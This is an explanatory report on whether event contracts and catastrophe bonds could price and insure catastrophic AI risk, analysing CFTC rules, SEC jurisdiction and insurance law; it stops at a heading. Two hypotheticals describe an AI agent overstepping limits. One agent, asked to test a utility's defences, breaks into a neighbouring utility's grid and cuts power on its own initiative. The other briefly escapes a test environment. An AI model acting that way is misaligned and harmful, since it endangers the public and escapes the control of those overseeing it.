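# Event contracts and catastrophe bonds for catastrophic AI risk

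## How event contracts and catastrophe bonds work, and which AI risks they might cover

Event contracts and catastrophe bonds are financial instruments whose payments depend on whether a stated event happens. An event contract usually pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The public trades these contracts on specialized exchanges called prediction markets. A catastrophe bond works more like insurance. Investors lend money for a few years at a high interest rate, and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster strikes. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s, mostly to cover earthquakes, hurricanes and other storms.

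Some people now want to use these instruments for severe accidents and attacks involving AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a commentary that proposes AI catastrophe bonds, argues that ordinary insurers struggle with these risks because AI has no long record of losses from which to calculate a premium, and because a single disaster could exceed any one insurer's capital. An event contract needs no loss record, because two people who disagree about the odds can trade one. Whether a US exchange may list a contract on an AI disaster is legally unsettled. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, approved a final rule on contested event contracts on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

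### What a one-dollar contract pays

An event contract might pay $1 if a hurricane closes the port of Houston before the end of next year. A buyer who thinks this might happen puts up 5 cents, and a seller who doubts it puts up the other 95. If the port closes, the buyer collects the whole dollar and makes 95 cents; otherwise, the seller collects it and makes 5 cents. Exchanges generally present the seller's side as buying "no" at 95 cents, which is the same trade as selling "yes" at 5.

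A buyer who puts the chance of closure at *p* expects to gain *p* × $1 − $0.05 on each contract, which is positive when *p* is above 5%. The seller's expected gain is the same expression with the sign reversed. So people trading only for profit will trade at 5 cents if one of them thinks the chance is higher than 5% and the other thinks it is lower. This is why traders and journalists read the price as a probability. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a contract at $0.60, which suggests a 60% chance in a liquid market. This reading works less well for very rare events. Bids on the exchange Kalshi run from $0.01 to $0.99, according to Sleeper's *Risk Disclosure for Cleared Swaps Customers*, so an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance has no accurate price there.

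Neither trader has to wait for the outcome, so a buyer can profit from growing fear of a disaster that never happens. If a storm forms in the Gulf and the price rises to 30 cents, the buyer can sell the contract and make 25 cents, even if the storm later turns away.

Most event contracts pay the whole dollar to one side, but the dollar can also be split. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, gives the example of a contract on the share of January days with at least an inch of snow in New York. If it snows that much on 7 of the 31 days, the "yes" side receives 23 cents and the "no" side receives 77.

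### The exchange, the clearing house and full collateral

The exchange writes the terms, lists the contract and matches buyers with sellers. Unlike a bookmaker, it does not take the other side of the bet. According to a federal court order of April 2025, Kalshi told the court that it is not a party to the contracts and does not set their prices.

Buyer and seller will probably never learn each other's names, so neither can judge whether the other can pay. The clearing house therefore stands between them and substitutes its own credit for theirs, which is the core of its legal definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). After the trade, the buyer has a claim on the clearing house rather than the seller. In the United States, every trade on a CFTC-registered exchange must go through a clearing house, and, as Kalbag and colleagues explain, ordinary individuals may not trade these contracts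 anywhere else.

The clearing house can easily keep its promise because the trade is fully collateralized. Both sides deposit their largest possible loss before the trade takes effect, which is 5 cents and 95 cents in the Houston case. The CFTC's definition requires the clearing house to hold, at all times, funds "sufficient to cover the maximum possible loss". In ordinary futures trading, a trader deposits only a fraction of the exposure (the margin) and must add more when the price moves the wrong way (a margin call). Fully collateralized positions never need additional deposits, so the clearing house doesn't face the risk that a member will fail to meet a margin call, as the CFTC's *Reporting and Information Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2023) points out.

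This protection ties up money, and for unlikely events nearly all of it belongs to the sellers. Suppose a shipping company wants $100 million if the port closes. At 5 cents each, it buys 100 million contracts, each paying $1, for $5 million, and the sellers must lock up the other $95 million. If the port stays open, the sellers earn $5 million on $95 million, or about 5.3%. That return is tolerable over one year, but over five years it is roughly 1% a year, less than a savings account might pay, unless the clearing house also passes on interest.

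Some event contracts may stop requiring full collateral. In September 2026, Kalshi asked the CFTC to allow margin on some contracts, excluding those on sports, culture and "mentions" (whether someone will say a given word), according to Hoffman (2026), *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*. The request covers only a few large traders, according to Tupikova (2026), *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*.

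### The parts of a catastrophe bond

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond is the party that wants protection. Suppose the sponsor is a Florida insurer that wants $200 million of cover for losses above $1 billion from a hurricane. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (Burnecki, Teuerle and Zdeb, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. A special purpose vehicle, which is a company that exists only for this deal, sells $200 million of bonds to investors. At the same time, it signs a contract to provide the sponsor with reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

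The vehicle invests the investors' $200 million in safe assets such as Treasury bills and holds them as collateral. Each year the insurer pays the vehicle a premium, say $16 million, which the vehicle passes on to the investors as their coupon, usually with the interest on the collateral. The bond commonly runs for three years. If no qualifying hurricane occurs in that time, the investors get their $200 million back and have earned $48 million in premiums for bearing the risk.

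If the hurricane arrives, the bond pays out only when the storm meets a written condition called the trigger. The vehicle then releases collateral to the insurer, and the investors permanently lose that part of their principal. The insurer does not have to pursue anyone for payment because the vehicle has held the money since the bond was issued.

How much they lose depends on the design. Medina and Wei (2026), in *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk*, compare two. Early bonds often had a cliff: the moment losses crossed the threshold, the whole principal was gone. A small difference in the loss estimate could then move the entire $200 million, which gave both sides a reason to fight over the estimate. The alternative is a sliding payout. With a loss of *x*, an attachment point *d* where payment begins, and a bond of size *w*, the share of principal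 lost is

min(1, max(0, (*x* − *d*) / *w*)).

For the Florida insurer, *d* is $1 billion and *w* is $200 million. If a hurricane costs the insurer $1.05 billion, investors lose a quarter of the principal, or $50 million. At $1.2 billion, the exhaustion point, they lose all of it. Recent World Bank bonds for Mexico ($595 million) and Chile ($350 million) use similar stepped or sliding scales.

The trigger can be based on the sponsor's own losses, the whole industry's losses, a physical measurement such as wind speed, or a model's estimate. The last three are often quicker to settle, but they bring basis risk, the chance that the payout does not match what the sponsor actually lost. For example, a hurricane might cause an insurer heavy losses while the measured wind speed stays just below the level that triggers a payout.

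Like the person who sold the Houston contract at 5 cents, an investor in such a bond hands over the maximum loss at the start and earns a modest return if the event doesn't happen. The two instruments differ in fit and scale. A bond's sponsor can shape the cover around its own losses, whereas an event contract pays every holder the same dollar, whether or not they were harmed. Catastrophe bonds are also a large, established business, with $65.5 billion outstanding in mid-2026, according to Medina and Wei. The proposal in AI Frontiers keeps the bond's structure and changes only the sponsor and the peril. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, would pay the coupon, and the bond would cover an AI disaster instead of a hurricane.

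### Pricing a risk and transferring it

Event contracts and catastrophe bonds can provide a public estimate of a risk, and they can move money to people who are harmed from people who agreed beforehand to bear the loss. US law recognizes both functions. The Commodity Exchange Act lists the public purposes of derivatives as "managing and assuming price risks, discovering prices, or disseminating pricing information". The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that preceded the December rule, opens its legal argument with this passage.

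A market can easily produce a good forecast without transferring much risk. If the Houston contract attracted a few hundred enthusiasts holding 20,000 contracts in total, the price might be an excellent forecast, because several of them are meteorologists. But the market could pay out at most $20,000, which is of no use to a shipping company with $100 million at stake. Even a much larger market might not transfer any risk if everyone in it is speculating. Hedgers trade to offset a loss they would otherwise bear, as an airline does when it locks in the price of jet fuel, and a market can run for years with hardly any of them.

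Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025, by the CFTC's count, and the number of new contracts listed rose from an average of five a year between 2006 and 2020 to about 1,600 in 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that sports reportedly make up more than 85% of the volume on Kalshi. In a panel discussion published by Brookings (2026), Sam Lazarus called event contracts a "dual use technology" that institutions could use for serious hedging, but judged that, measured by dollars, they are for now mainly used for speculation and gambling.

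Transferring risk without publicly pricing it is just as common, though less noticed. When a power company privately buys a $300 million insurance policy, it transfers a lot of risk, but outsiders may never learn the premium. A catastrophe bond mainly transfers risk, but its coupon also provides some information about how investors see that risk. However, the coupon includes any extra return they demand because the risk is unfamiliar.

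For AI risks, the distinction between providing information and compensating victims matters because an instrument can do one without the other. Governments might learn something new from a market on an AI event even if the market is too small to compensate anybody. A bond might compensate victims of a cyberattack promptly but provide almost no information about the danger of a worse one.

### From a billion-dollar outage to extinction

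People use the phrase "catastrophic AI risk" for events of very different sizes. At the lower end, a faulty AI system might take down payment networks for two days and cost businesses $1 billion. That is an ordinary sum for the catastrophe bond market, and a few bonds of the size Mexico and Chile have used would cover it. The examples in AI Frontiers start at about this size or somewhat larger: an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages the power grid, or one that steals sensitive data and installs ransomware.

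For larger losses, there may not be enough capital. Natural catastrophes cost insurers $137 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Burnecki and colleagues. An AI disaster that caused losses on that scale would cost more than twice the value of all the catastrophe bonds now outstanding. Insurers have survived years like that, but they had premiums from millions of policies to draw on, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

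Compensation loses its meaning well before a catastrophe is severe enough to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Even AI Frontiers does not suggest that a bond would pay for extinction. It suggests that charging developers a higher coupon for weaker safety practices could lead them to improve those practices, which would make the worst outcomes less likely too.

People might want to trade on some events that are not disasters. A leap in what AI models can do harms nobody by itself, and a government ban on training them may be meant to prevent harm. Either event could still have large financial effects, and might provide information about the risk of disaster. The five hypothetical contracts below cover both disasters and events like these.

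- Contract A pays $1 if METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports before January 1, 2028 that any model has a 50% time horizon above 500 hours.
- Contract B pays $1 if, before January 1, 2028, the US federal government enacts a law or issues an order that halts all training of frontier AI models in the country for at least 30 days.
- Contract C pays $1 if, before January 1, 2028, an AI-driven attack cuts power to at least one million customers in a single US region for more than 24 consecutive hours.
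- Contract D pays $1 if insured losses attributed to AI exceed $10 billion worldwide in calendar year 2027.
- Contract E pays $1 if AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years of the first day of trading.

The time horizon in contract A measures task length. A model with a 50% time horizon of 500 hours succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Few people would suffer a direct loss on the day METR published such a figure, so A is mostly a pricing instrument. Contract B covers a halt, which would cost developers and their suppliers revenue from the first week, so they might well pay for protection.

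C and D are the closest to conventional insurance, and either could trigger a catastrophe bond or be the subject of an event contract. D resembles some of the first event contracts on US exchanges, which were based on insured property losses by region in the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service. But D covers losses "attributed" to AI, so someone would have to decide which losses AI had caused.

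E pays one dollar, like the rest. To collect it, a buyer would have to survive the deaths of more than 800 million people, and the clearing house would have to still be operating. To profit sooner, the buyer would need the price to rise before the deaths occurred.

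## Whether the CFTC's public-interest rule would allow AI event contracts

A US exchange could probably list contract A, on METR's time-horizon report, and contract B, on a federal halt to AI training. The CFTC would probably bar contract C, on an AI-driven attack on the power grid, and contract E, on the deaths of a tenth of humanity. It might allow or bar contract D, on insured losses. These outcomes depend on the Special Rule, a provision Congress added to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms.

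An exchange can list a contract without the CFTC's permission by certifying that it complies with the law, and trading can begin on the next business day. The Special Rule lets the CFTC stop a contract that is "contrary to the public interest", but only if the contract involves an activity that Congress listed (an "enumerated activity"): terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. The CFTC can add similar activities by regulation, though as of June 2026 it had never done so.

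The CFTC's December rule amends Regulation 40.11, which puts the Special Rule into practice, and adds Appendix F, which describes the factors the agency will weigh when using this power. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). It keeps the June proposal's central test for when a contract "involves" an activity, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The examples below, the definitions of terrorism and war, and the view that some contracts are "highly likely" to fail all come from the proposal. The CFTC may have changed any of these in the final text.

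### From a flat ban to case-by-case review

In 2011 the CFTC wrote Regulation 40.11 as a flat ban on exchanges listing any contract on an event that "involves, relates to, or references" an enumerated activity. In practice, the agency still made a separate public-interest finding both times it blocked a contract, and both cases concerned elections.

In 2012 the CFTC blocked contracts from the exchange Nadex on who would win the presidency and control Congress. It reasoned that buying one meant betting on other people's contest, so the contract, "considered as a whole", involved gaming. In 2023 it blocked Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress for much the same reason, adding that many states outlaw betting on elections. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington threw out the order. Buying any event contract means staking money on something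 uncertain, so on the CFTC's reading every event contract would involve gaming, and Congress would have had no reason to list particular activities. The judge held that the test applies to the event being traded, and that an election is not a game. She did not decide whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

While that case was pending, the CFTC proposed in 2024 to make the ban explicit. According to Gayed, the proposal would have made any contract involving an enumerated activity automatically contrary to the public interest. The agency withdrew it in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig, and published the present framework in June.

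The CFTC also abandoned the "economic purpose" test that it had used against Nadex and Kalshi. From 1974 to 2000, it expected every new futures contract to be useful for hedging or setting prices. Congress repealed the provision behind the test in 2000, but the agency argued in both election cases that the Special Rule had revived it. The CFTC now considers the test controversial, hard to administer and of limited use, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The agency also notes that nobody ever used the old test to prohibit a futures contract. Dropping the test helps a contract like A, which has little use as a hedge.

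### When a contract "involves" an activity

The first of three steps in the CFTC's June analysis is to check that the contract depends on an occurrence, the extent of an occurrence, or a contingency. All five sample contracts do. Congress made an exception for changes in certain prices and rates, but the statute identifies them by citing a section that does not exist. The CFTC treats this as a drafting error and reads the exception as covering interest rates, inflation and other broad economic measures. A contract on US economic growth would therefore fall outside the Special Rule, even if everyone trading it were using it to bet on AI.

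Most disputes will be about the next step, whether the contract involves an enumerated activity. It does only if an occurrence *in that activity* determines how the contract settles. For example, a contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war. A contract on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not, even though fighting would reduce the flow, because it settles on a measurement of commercial shipping.

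The CFTC draws a similar line for crime. A contract on whether someone will commit a murder involves an unlawful activity, but a contract on whether Bernard Madoff is convicted by a certain date for his Ponzi scheme does not, because a conviction is a lawful act by a court.

The example closest to AI is a contract on a cyberattack that shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than 24 hours. The CFTC says the contract involves terrorism if it requires the US government's cybersecurity agency to attribute the attack to a state-sponsored or politically motivated actor. But a contract on whether the government tightens airport screening does not involve terrorism, because changing screening procedures is a lawful agency decision.

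The CFTC will treat a contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination if any of these could determine how it settles, so an exchange cannot avoid the Special Rule by leaving the cause out of the contract. For example, a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date involves assassination. The exchange can fix this by listing the ways of leaving office that count, such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death. The CFTC also considers a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities remain functional to involve war, because an act of war could disable them.

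That last example is hard to reconcile with the one about oil, because a war could decide either contract. Perhaps the difference is that oil shipments rise and fall for many ordinary reasons, whereas few things other than a bombing would suddenly disable an enrichment plant. But the CFTC does not draw that distinction when it discusses the two examples. The distinction matters a lot for AI contracts, because either an accident or an attack could cause the same blackout or financial loss.

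### What the CFTC would weigh

A contract that involves an enumerated activity is not automatically illegal. As a last step, the CFTC decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest, and no single factor is decisive.

A contract's usefulness for hedging counts strongly in its favor, although the exchange does not have to prove that usefulness. So does any information in the price that could help people make economic decisions. The CFTC interprets this generously, suggesting in its June proposal that even contracts on how many points a basketball player will score could, together with other prices, help businesses forecast demand. It would also view a contract more favorably if banning it would merely push trading to less regulated foreign markets.

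The CFTC would count four things against a contract: a particular risk of manipulation, unclear settlement terms, incentives to leak confidential information, and any difficulty the exchange would have in policing trades. It would also be skeptical of prices on events that only insiders understand, if the law forbids those insiders to trade. Its example is a contract on where a military attack will occur. Only soldiers and officials would know the location, so other people's trades would mostly be guesses.

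The CFTC goes further for contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, calling all of them "highly likely" to be against the public interest. One worry is that someone might carry out an attack to collect the payout. Another is that people planning an attack could buy "no" contracts to push the price down and make the authorities relax. They would lose that money if the attack succeeded, but the loss might be small for a well-funded group. The CFTC also argues that anyone who uncovers a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading on it.

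Contracts on federal crimes are also "highly likely" to fail, while contracts on acts that only state law forbids are "likely" to. Contracts on general crime rates over a wide area and a long period are an exception, because insurers and planners can use the figures and the contracts give nobody much reason to commit a particular crime.

### Ten days to begin, ninety to decide

The CFTC must start its review within 10 days of a contract's listing and finish within 90 days. CoinLab reports that both limits are in the final rule. The June proposal divides the 90 days into stages. The agency's head of market oversight sends the exchange a statement of concerns by day 15, and the exchange can reply by day 30 and offer to reword the contract. Staff may recommend a decision by day 60, and the exchange can answer by day 70. If the commissioners issue no order by day 90, the contract can keep trading.

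It may also trade during the review. The CFTC can ask an exchange to suspend a contract, but the Special Rule does not require the exchange to do so. KPMG (2026) warns that contracts could trade before the CFTC finds them contrary to the public interest. If the agency then bars a contract, traders' positions are closed out. A power company that had bought protection through C might therefore lose it after three months, perhaps just as the danger was growing.

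Exchanges now list so many new contracts that the 10-day limit leaves the CFTC little time to notice a problem. To save work, the agency proposes to review similar contracts as a group. A single order could then block every exchange's version of an AI cyberattack contract.

### The case for a flat ban

Some critics wanted the CFTC to keep and enforce a ban. In April 2026, eight US senators, including Jeff Merkley, urged the agency to prohibit all contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sports. A Native American tribe argued that Congress had already banned contracts on the enumerated activities. Marquez (2026) reports in *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue* that the June proposal drew "fierce opposition" from gaming and financial interests.

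The critics can cite the Special Rule's author, then-Senator Blanche Lincoln, who told the Senate in 2010 that she wanted to prevent markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". That description fits C and E well, and arguably D. But Lincoln took a narrower view in an April 2026 letter to the CFTC. She wrote that the agency should prohibit contracts that refer directly to specific acts of terrorism, assassinations of named people or military operations, and allow contracts that help people manage real economic exposure.

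The trading firm Susquehanna and the Coalition for Prediction Markets opposed blanket bans. They have the stronger argument about the statute, under which the CFTC "may" find these contracts contrary to the public interest. That wording would make little sense if Congress had already decided the question. But a blanket ban would keep a contract on a terrorist attack from trading during a three-month review, so critics of the contracts have the stronger argument about timing.

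How broadly the CFTC interprets "involves" matters more for the AI contracts than whether the ban is automatic. C as written would probably fail either way. But under the 2011 wording, the CFTC could have argued that a contract on electricity supply "relates to" terrorism because terrorists might attack the grid. The new test requires more than that connection.

### Where the sample contracts fall

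Contract A settles on a report from METR, and publishing test results is not an enumerated activity. AI evaluations would not be "gaming" under the CFTC's proposed definition either, even though they have rules and measure skill. The definition covers only activities that people typically take part in for recreation or to entertain others, and people don't run AI evaluations for those reasons. The CFTC would therefore have no reason to reach the public-interest question for A.

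B is even safer, because the CFTC lists the enactment of laws among the events that generally fall outside the Special Rule. The CFTC also mentions that businesses can use contracts on legislation and regulation to protect themselves against risks they cannot hedge in stock or commodity markets. A developer worried about a halt to training faces such a risk. Even if the government ordered the halt in response to a terrorist attack, the order would be a lawful government decision, like the change in airport screening.

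D is harder to classify. A total of insured losses is a measurement, like the volume of oil, and the CFTC approved futures on catastrophe insurance in 1992. But the losses in D could come from faulty software or from AI-run cyberattacks, including acts of war and terrorism, so a skeptical official could compare D to the contract on Iran's enrichment facilities.

If D reached the public-interest stage, the exchange would have a decent case. Insurers could hedge with the contract, and because it is based on a worldwide annual total, it gives people little incentive to commit any particular crime. But the exception for crime rates covers unlawful activity, and the CFTC offers no matching exception for war or terrorism. The exchange would be safer excluding losses from both, although this would remove some of the losses that insurers most want to cover.

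Contract E pays if AI "causes" the deaths, which could happen in a war fought with AI weapons or after terrorists used AI to design a pathogen. Because its terms exclude neither, E involves both war and terrorism. There is little reason to worry that someone will cause the event to collect the payout, since hardly anyone would kill 800 million people for money. But E has almost no value as a hedge. If the exchange limited E to accidents that no person intended, the CFTC could still add a similar activity to the list or challenge the exchange's claim that the contract complies with other rules.

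### Rewriting the blackout contract

The "AI-driven attack" in C would normally be a federal crime. The New York example suggests that the CFTC would also call it terrorism if it had a political motive. The exchange might try different wording.

| What would make the contract pay | Likely treatment | Drawback for someone hedging an AI attack |
|---|---|---|
| A million customers lose power for over 24 hours, whatever the cause | Probably involves war or terrorism, because either could cause the blackout | Also pays after hurricanes and ice storms |
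| Electricity delivered in the region falls below a stated amount | Probably allowed, by analogy with oil shipments | A serious blackout might barely affect the total |
| A fault in an AI control system causes the blackout, with deliberate attacks excluded | Probably allowed, because the terms exclude the enumerated activities | Does not cover attacks at all |

The version based on electricity delivered looks the most promising legally, but it would be a poor hedge. Suppose the region has 10 million customers who all use the same amount of power. If a million of them lost power for a day, deliveries that month would fall by only about 0.3%. Deliveries that day would fall by 10%, but a mild weekend might have a similar effect. The price would mostly reflect the weather, so traders would learn little about AI from it.

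An exchange would be unwise to rely on a literal reading of the CFTC's wording to list the version that covers any blackout in the United States. That reading might allow the contract, even though a domestic attacker could trigger the payment. The CFTC defines terrorism as something that happens outside the United States, because attacks inside the country are already unlawful. Also, when it warns exchanges about leaving out the cause, it mentions terrorism, war and assassination but not unlawful activity in general. But in its New York example, the CFTC treats an attack inside the country as terrorism, and its definition of war has no geographical limit, so it would include a foreign military's attack on the US grid.

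### An attack that nobody ordered

Suppose a utility asks an AI agent to test its defenses against hackers. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a neighboring utility's control system and cuts off service to a million homes. This might well count as an AI-driven attack under C, but it is less obvious that it would be an "unlawful activity" under the Special Rule.

The AI agent's break-in might not be a crime. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. An AI system is not a legal person who can commit that crime, and the utility's managers may have supervised the agent badly, but they did not intend the break-in.

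However, the Special Rule refers to activity that is unlawful under "any" federal or state law, which could include more than crimes. A court might find the utility negligent, and the CFTC mentions common law as well as statutes when it explains how states make something illegal. On this reading, the agent's break-in would qualify. But so would many oil spills, train derailments and factory fires, and the CFTC could end up reviewing contracts on ordinary industrial accidents. The CFTC's examples of unlawful conduct are murder and securities fraud. Its main objections, that a contract might encourage criminals or compromise a police investigation, hardly apply to accidents. The narrower reading, which would exclude AI accidents where no person is guilty of a crime, is probably better.

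The CFTC would also have trouble calling the break-in terrorism. Its proposed definition requires some coercion or intimidation and some connection to political or social groups or ideologies. An agent trying to complete a security test meets neither requirement.

This reasoning does not justify allowing C, because C also pays for attacks that people order. An exchange could exclude those attacks, but someone would then have to determine whether anybody had told the agent to attack. That might take investigators months, and the answer might depend on records the public could not check. The narrower contract would also still pay a trader who ordered an attack and hid the instructions.

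### A developer that trades on its own model

The Special Rule applies only to contracts on what the Commodity Exchange Act calls an "excluded commodity". One branch of the term's definition covers almost any event with financial, commercial or economic consequences, if the event is "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract.

Suppose a developer buys a million "yes" contracts on A at 20 cents each, then gives METR a powerful model it had been holding back. METR reports a time horizon of 600 hours, and the developer makes $800,000. The developer controlled whether METR could test the model, though not what METR measured, so it is unclear whether the event was beyond its control in the sense Congress meant.

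If the answer is no, the contract would fall outside that branch of the definition, and the CFTC might lose its power to bar it under the Special Rule. This makes little difference for A, which involves no enumerated activity anyway. But by the same logic, a contract on a blackout would escape the Special Rule if one of the traders planned to cause the blackout, which Congress can hardly have intended. It would make more sense to ask, when the exchange lists the contract, whether the event is generally beyond traders' control.

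The CFTC's June proposal would also reduce the problem by extending the Special Rule to every branch of the definition. The 2011 regulation covered only the branch that deals with events. One of the other branches includes some measures of economic or commercial risk and has no condition about control. D might qualify under that branch, although a contract on a single attack probably would not.

A contract outside the Special Rule must still meet other requirements. It could be a swap, since the legal definition covers payments that depend on an event with potential economic consequences, whether or not the parties control the event. The exchange may also list only contracts that are not "readily susceptible to manipulation". That requirement is likely to be a bigger obstacle for A than the Special Rule, because a few developers decide when to release the models that METR tests.

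The CFTC dealt with a similar problem in June 2010, when it approved contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. A studio can influence that revenue by changing the release date, the marketing budget or the number of screens. The exchange's rules required large traders who controlled these factors to inform it of their decisions. Studios that traded on their own films needed internal barriers around sensitive information, and employees who compiled the revenue figures could not trade. An exchange could adopt similar rules for A, treating developers like the studios and METR's staff like the employees who compiled the figures. The safeguards were never tested for films, however, because Congress excluded box-office receipts from the definition of a commodity a month after the approval, and the *Takers* contracts never traded.

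## Securities, insurance and state gambling law

An AI contract that passes the CFTC's public-interest test may still face legal obstacles under securities, insurance or state gambling law. Securities law mainly affects contracts about a single developer, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may regulate instead of the CFTC. Insurance law is easier to avoid, as long as the contract pays every holder without requiring proof of a loss. State gambling law is the biggest threat. It could cover all five sample contracts, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether it applies to CFTC-registered exchanges. A catastrophe bond avoids most of these problems, but only large institutions can buy one directly.

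### When a contract about one developer belongs to the SEC

Many event contracts are swaps because they pay out on events with potential economic consequences. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over "security-based swaps". An event contract is a security-based swap if the event relates to "a single issuer of a security" and "directly affects the financial statements, financial condition, or financial obligations of the issuer". The CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026) quotes this definition and asks whether it needs clarifying.

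Suppose an exchange wants to list the contract "Will developer X disclose a serious safety incident before 2028?" X is a single company, so the contract meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second, a direct effect on X's finances, depends on the incident. If X has to withdraw its best-selling model for a month and loses $2 billion in revenue, the effect is direct. But X might disclose that an AI agent briefly escaped a test environment, which takes only some staff time to deal with. Customers might leave because of the news, but that effect is arguably indirect. The exchange has to classify the contract before anyone knows what kind of incident will occur, so a cautious exchange would assume that the SEC has jurisdiction.

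The agencies have not said which reading is right. In their June 2026 request for comment, they ask specifically when an event "directly affects" a company. *SEC and CFTC jointly request comment on product definitions* (2026), a post on the legal blog freewritings.law, also highlights this question. In the SEC announcement, CFTC chairman Michael Selig blamed "longstanding ambiguities" in the law for holding back competition and innovation.

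The definition refers to an issuer of a security, which can include a private developer because shares sold to venture funds are securities too. But a listed developer publishes quarterly accounts, which make it easier to show that an incident affected its finances. The SEC would also have more reason to care about a listed developer, because someone who knew about an undisclosed incident could trade the event contract instead of the shares. Stephanie (2026) reports in *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* that the SEC is already watching prediction markets for insider trading and fraud, and that contracts on corporate earnings have raised new questions about which agency is in charge.

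If the contract on X is a security-based swap, the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction does not cover it. Ordinary individuals could trade it only on a national securities exchange, and only after someone registered the offering with the SEC. These requirements are an obstacle for a prediction market, but securities exchanges have begun to offer similar products. In October 2026 the SEC allowed the exchange operator Cboe to list yes-or-no options that pay $1 depending on figures reported by 23 companies (Tupikova, 2026, *SEC Approves Cboe Binary Options on 23 Companies' KPIs*). A contract on a listed developer's revenue would fit that model well. A safety incident is not a figure in a company's accounts, so Cboe would probably need separate approval to list a contract on one.

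### Contracts on the whole industry

The contract "Will any frontier developer disclose a serious safety incident before 2028?" is much less likely to be a security-based swap, because the event does not relate to a single issuer. The same reasoning applies to contracts B and D, since the federal halt in B would affect every developer and D adds up insured losses worldwide. The METR report in contract A would concern one company's model, but nobody knows in advance which company, and a test score does not directly change any company's financial statements.

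The exchange should avoid naming a short list of developers. The definition of a security-based swap also covers events relating to the companies in a "narrow-based security index", which generally includes any index of nine or fewer securities. A contract on whether one of five named developers will disclose an incident might therefore fall under the SEC's jurisdiction. Contract C could raise the same problem if the exchange rewrote it to name the utility whose customers lose power.

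A contract that combines events can fall under both agencies. For example, a contract that pays if X suffers a costly incident or if the government halts all AI training could be a "mixed swap", which has elements of both kinds, although the agencies say they intend that category to be narrow.

The industry-wide version is a worse hedge for many buyers. A hospital that relies on X's models would collect if a rival developer had the incident, even though the hospital lost nothing. But the price might still reveal quite a lot about X, even if the legal boundary keeps X's name out of the contract. If traders believe that X accounts for nine-tenths of the danger, the price will mostly reflect their opinion of X.

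### Insurance requires a loss

A person has an insurable interest in something if its damage or destruction would cost them money. You can insure your own house against fire, but not a stranger's. The British Parliament imposed a similar requirement on life insurance in 1774, after people began buying policies on the lives of strangers. The rule prevents people from using insurance to gamble, and it removes one motive for arson and murder.

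When the SEC and CFTC defined swaps in 2012, they adopted a test for identifying insurance. To qualify under the general test, a contract must satisfy three conditions:

- The buyer has an insurable interest and carries the risk of loss throughout the life of the contract.
- The buyer must prove that a loss occurred, and the payment cannot exceed the value of the insurable interest.
- Nobody trades the contract separately from the insured interest.

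The seller must also be an insurer under government supervision or fall into one of a few related categories. The agencies exempted familiar products, such as life and property insurance, from the three conditions when a regulated insurer sells them. An exchange-traded event contract fails every part of the test, although failing it does not automatically make a contract a swap.

Suppose a utility wants protection against the blackout in contract C. If it buys an insurance policy with a limit of $100 million and the blackout costs it $30 million, it must document the damage and can collect at most $30 million. If it buys 100 million event contracts instead, it collects $100 million without documenting any damage. A hedge fund in another state that lost nothing could collect the same amount by buying the same contracts.

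State regulators have drawn much the same distinction. In 2000 New York's insurance department concluded that weather derivatives were not insurance, because their terms did not require the buyer to suffer a loss to be paid. It took the same view that year of credit default swaps, which pay if a borrower fails to repay a debt. Federal law now prevents states from regulating a swap as insurance. This matters a lot for AI contracts, because a trader who sold insurance against a blackout would need a license in each state, and almost none of the people who might take the "no" side of C at 95 cents could get one.

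The distinction can look artificial, since a utility that buys C is using it as insurance. New York's regulator came to doubt it in September 2008, after the insurance group AIG had sold far more credit default swaps than it could pay for. The regulator announced that it would treat some of these swaps as insurance if the buyer owned the debt, but shelved the plan two months later as federal regulators took up the issue. AIG got into trouble because it had not set aside enough money to cover its swaps. Event contracts are fully collateralized, so there is much less reason to require their sellers to hold reserves as insurers do.

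Some existing products straddle the boundary. In an industry loss warranty, a reinsurer pays an insurer if total losses across the industry exceed a stated amount. To qualify as reinsurance, the contract usually also requires the buyer to have suffered some loss of its own, often a very small one. Insurers could buy a private version of contract D in this form, with the same $10 billion trigger and a requirement that each buyer show it had paid some AI-related claims.

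### The fight over state gambling law

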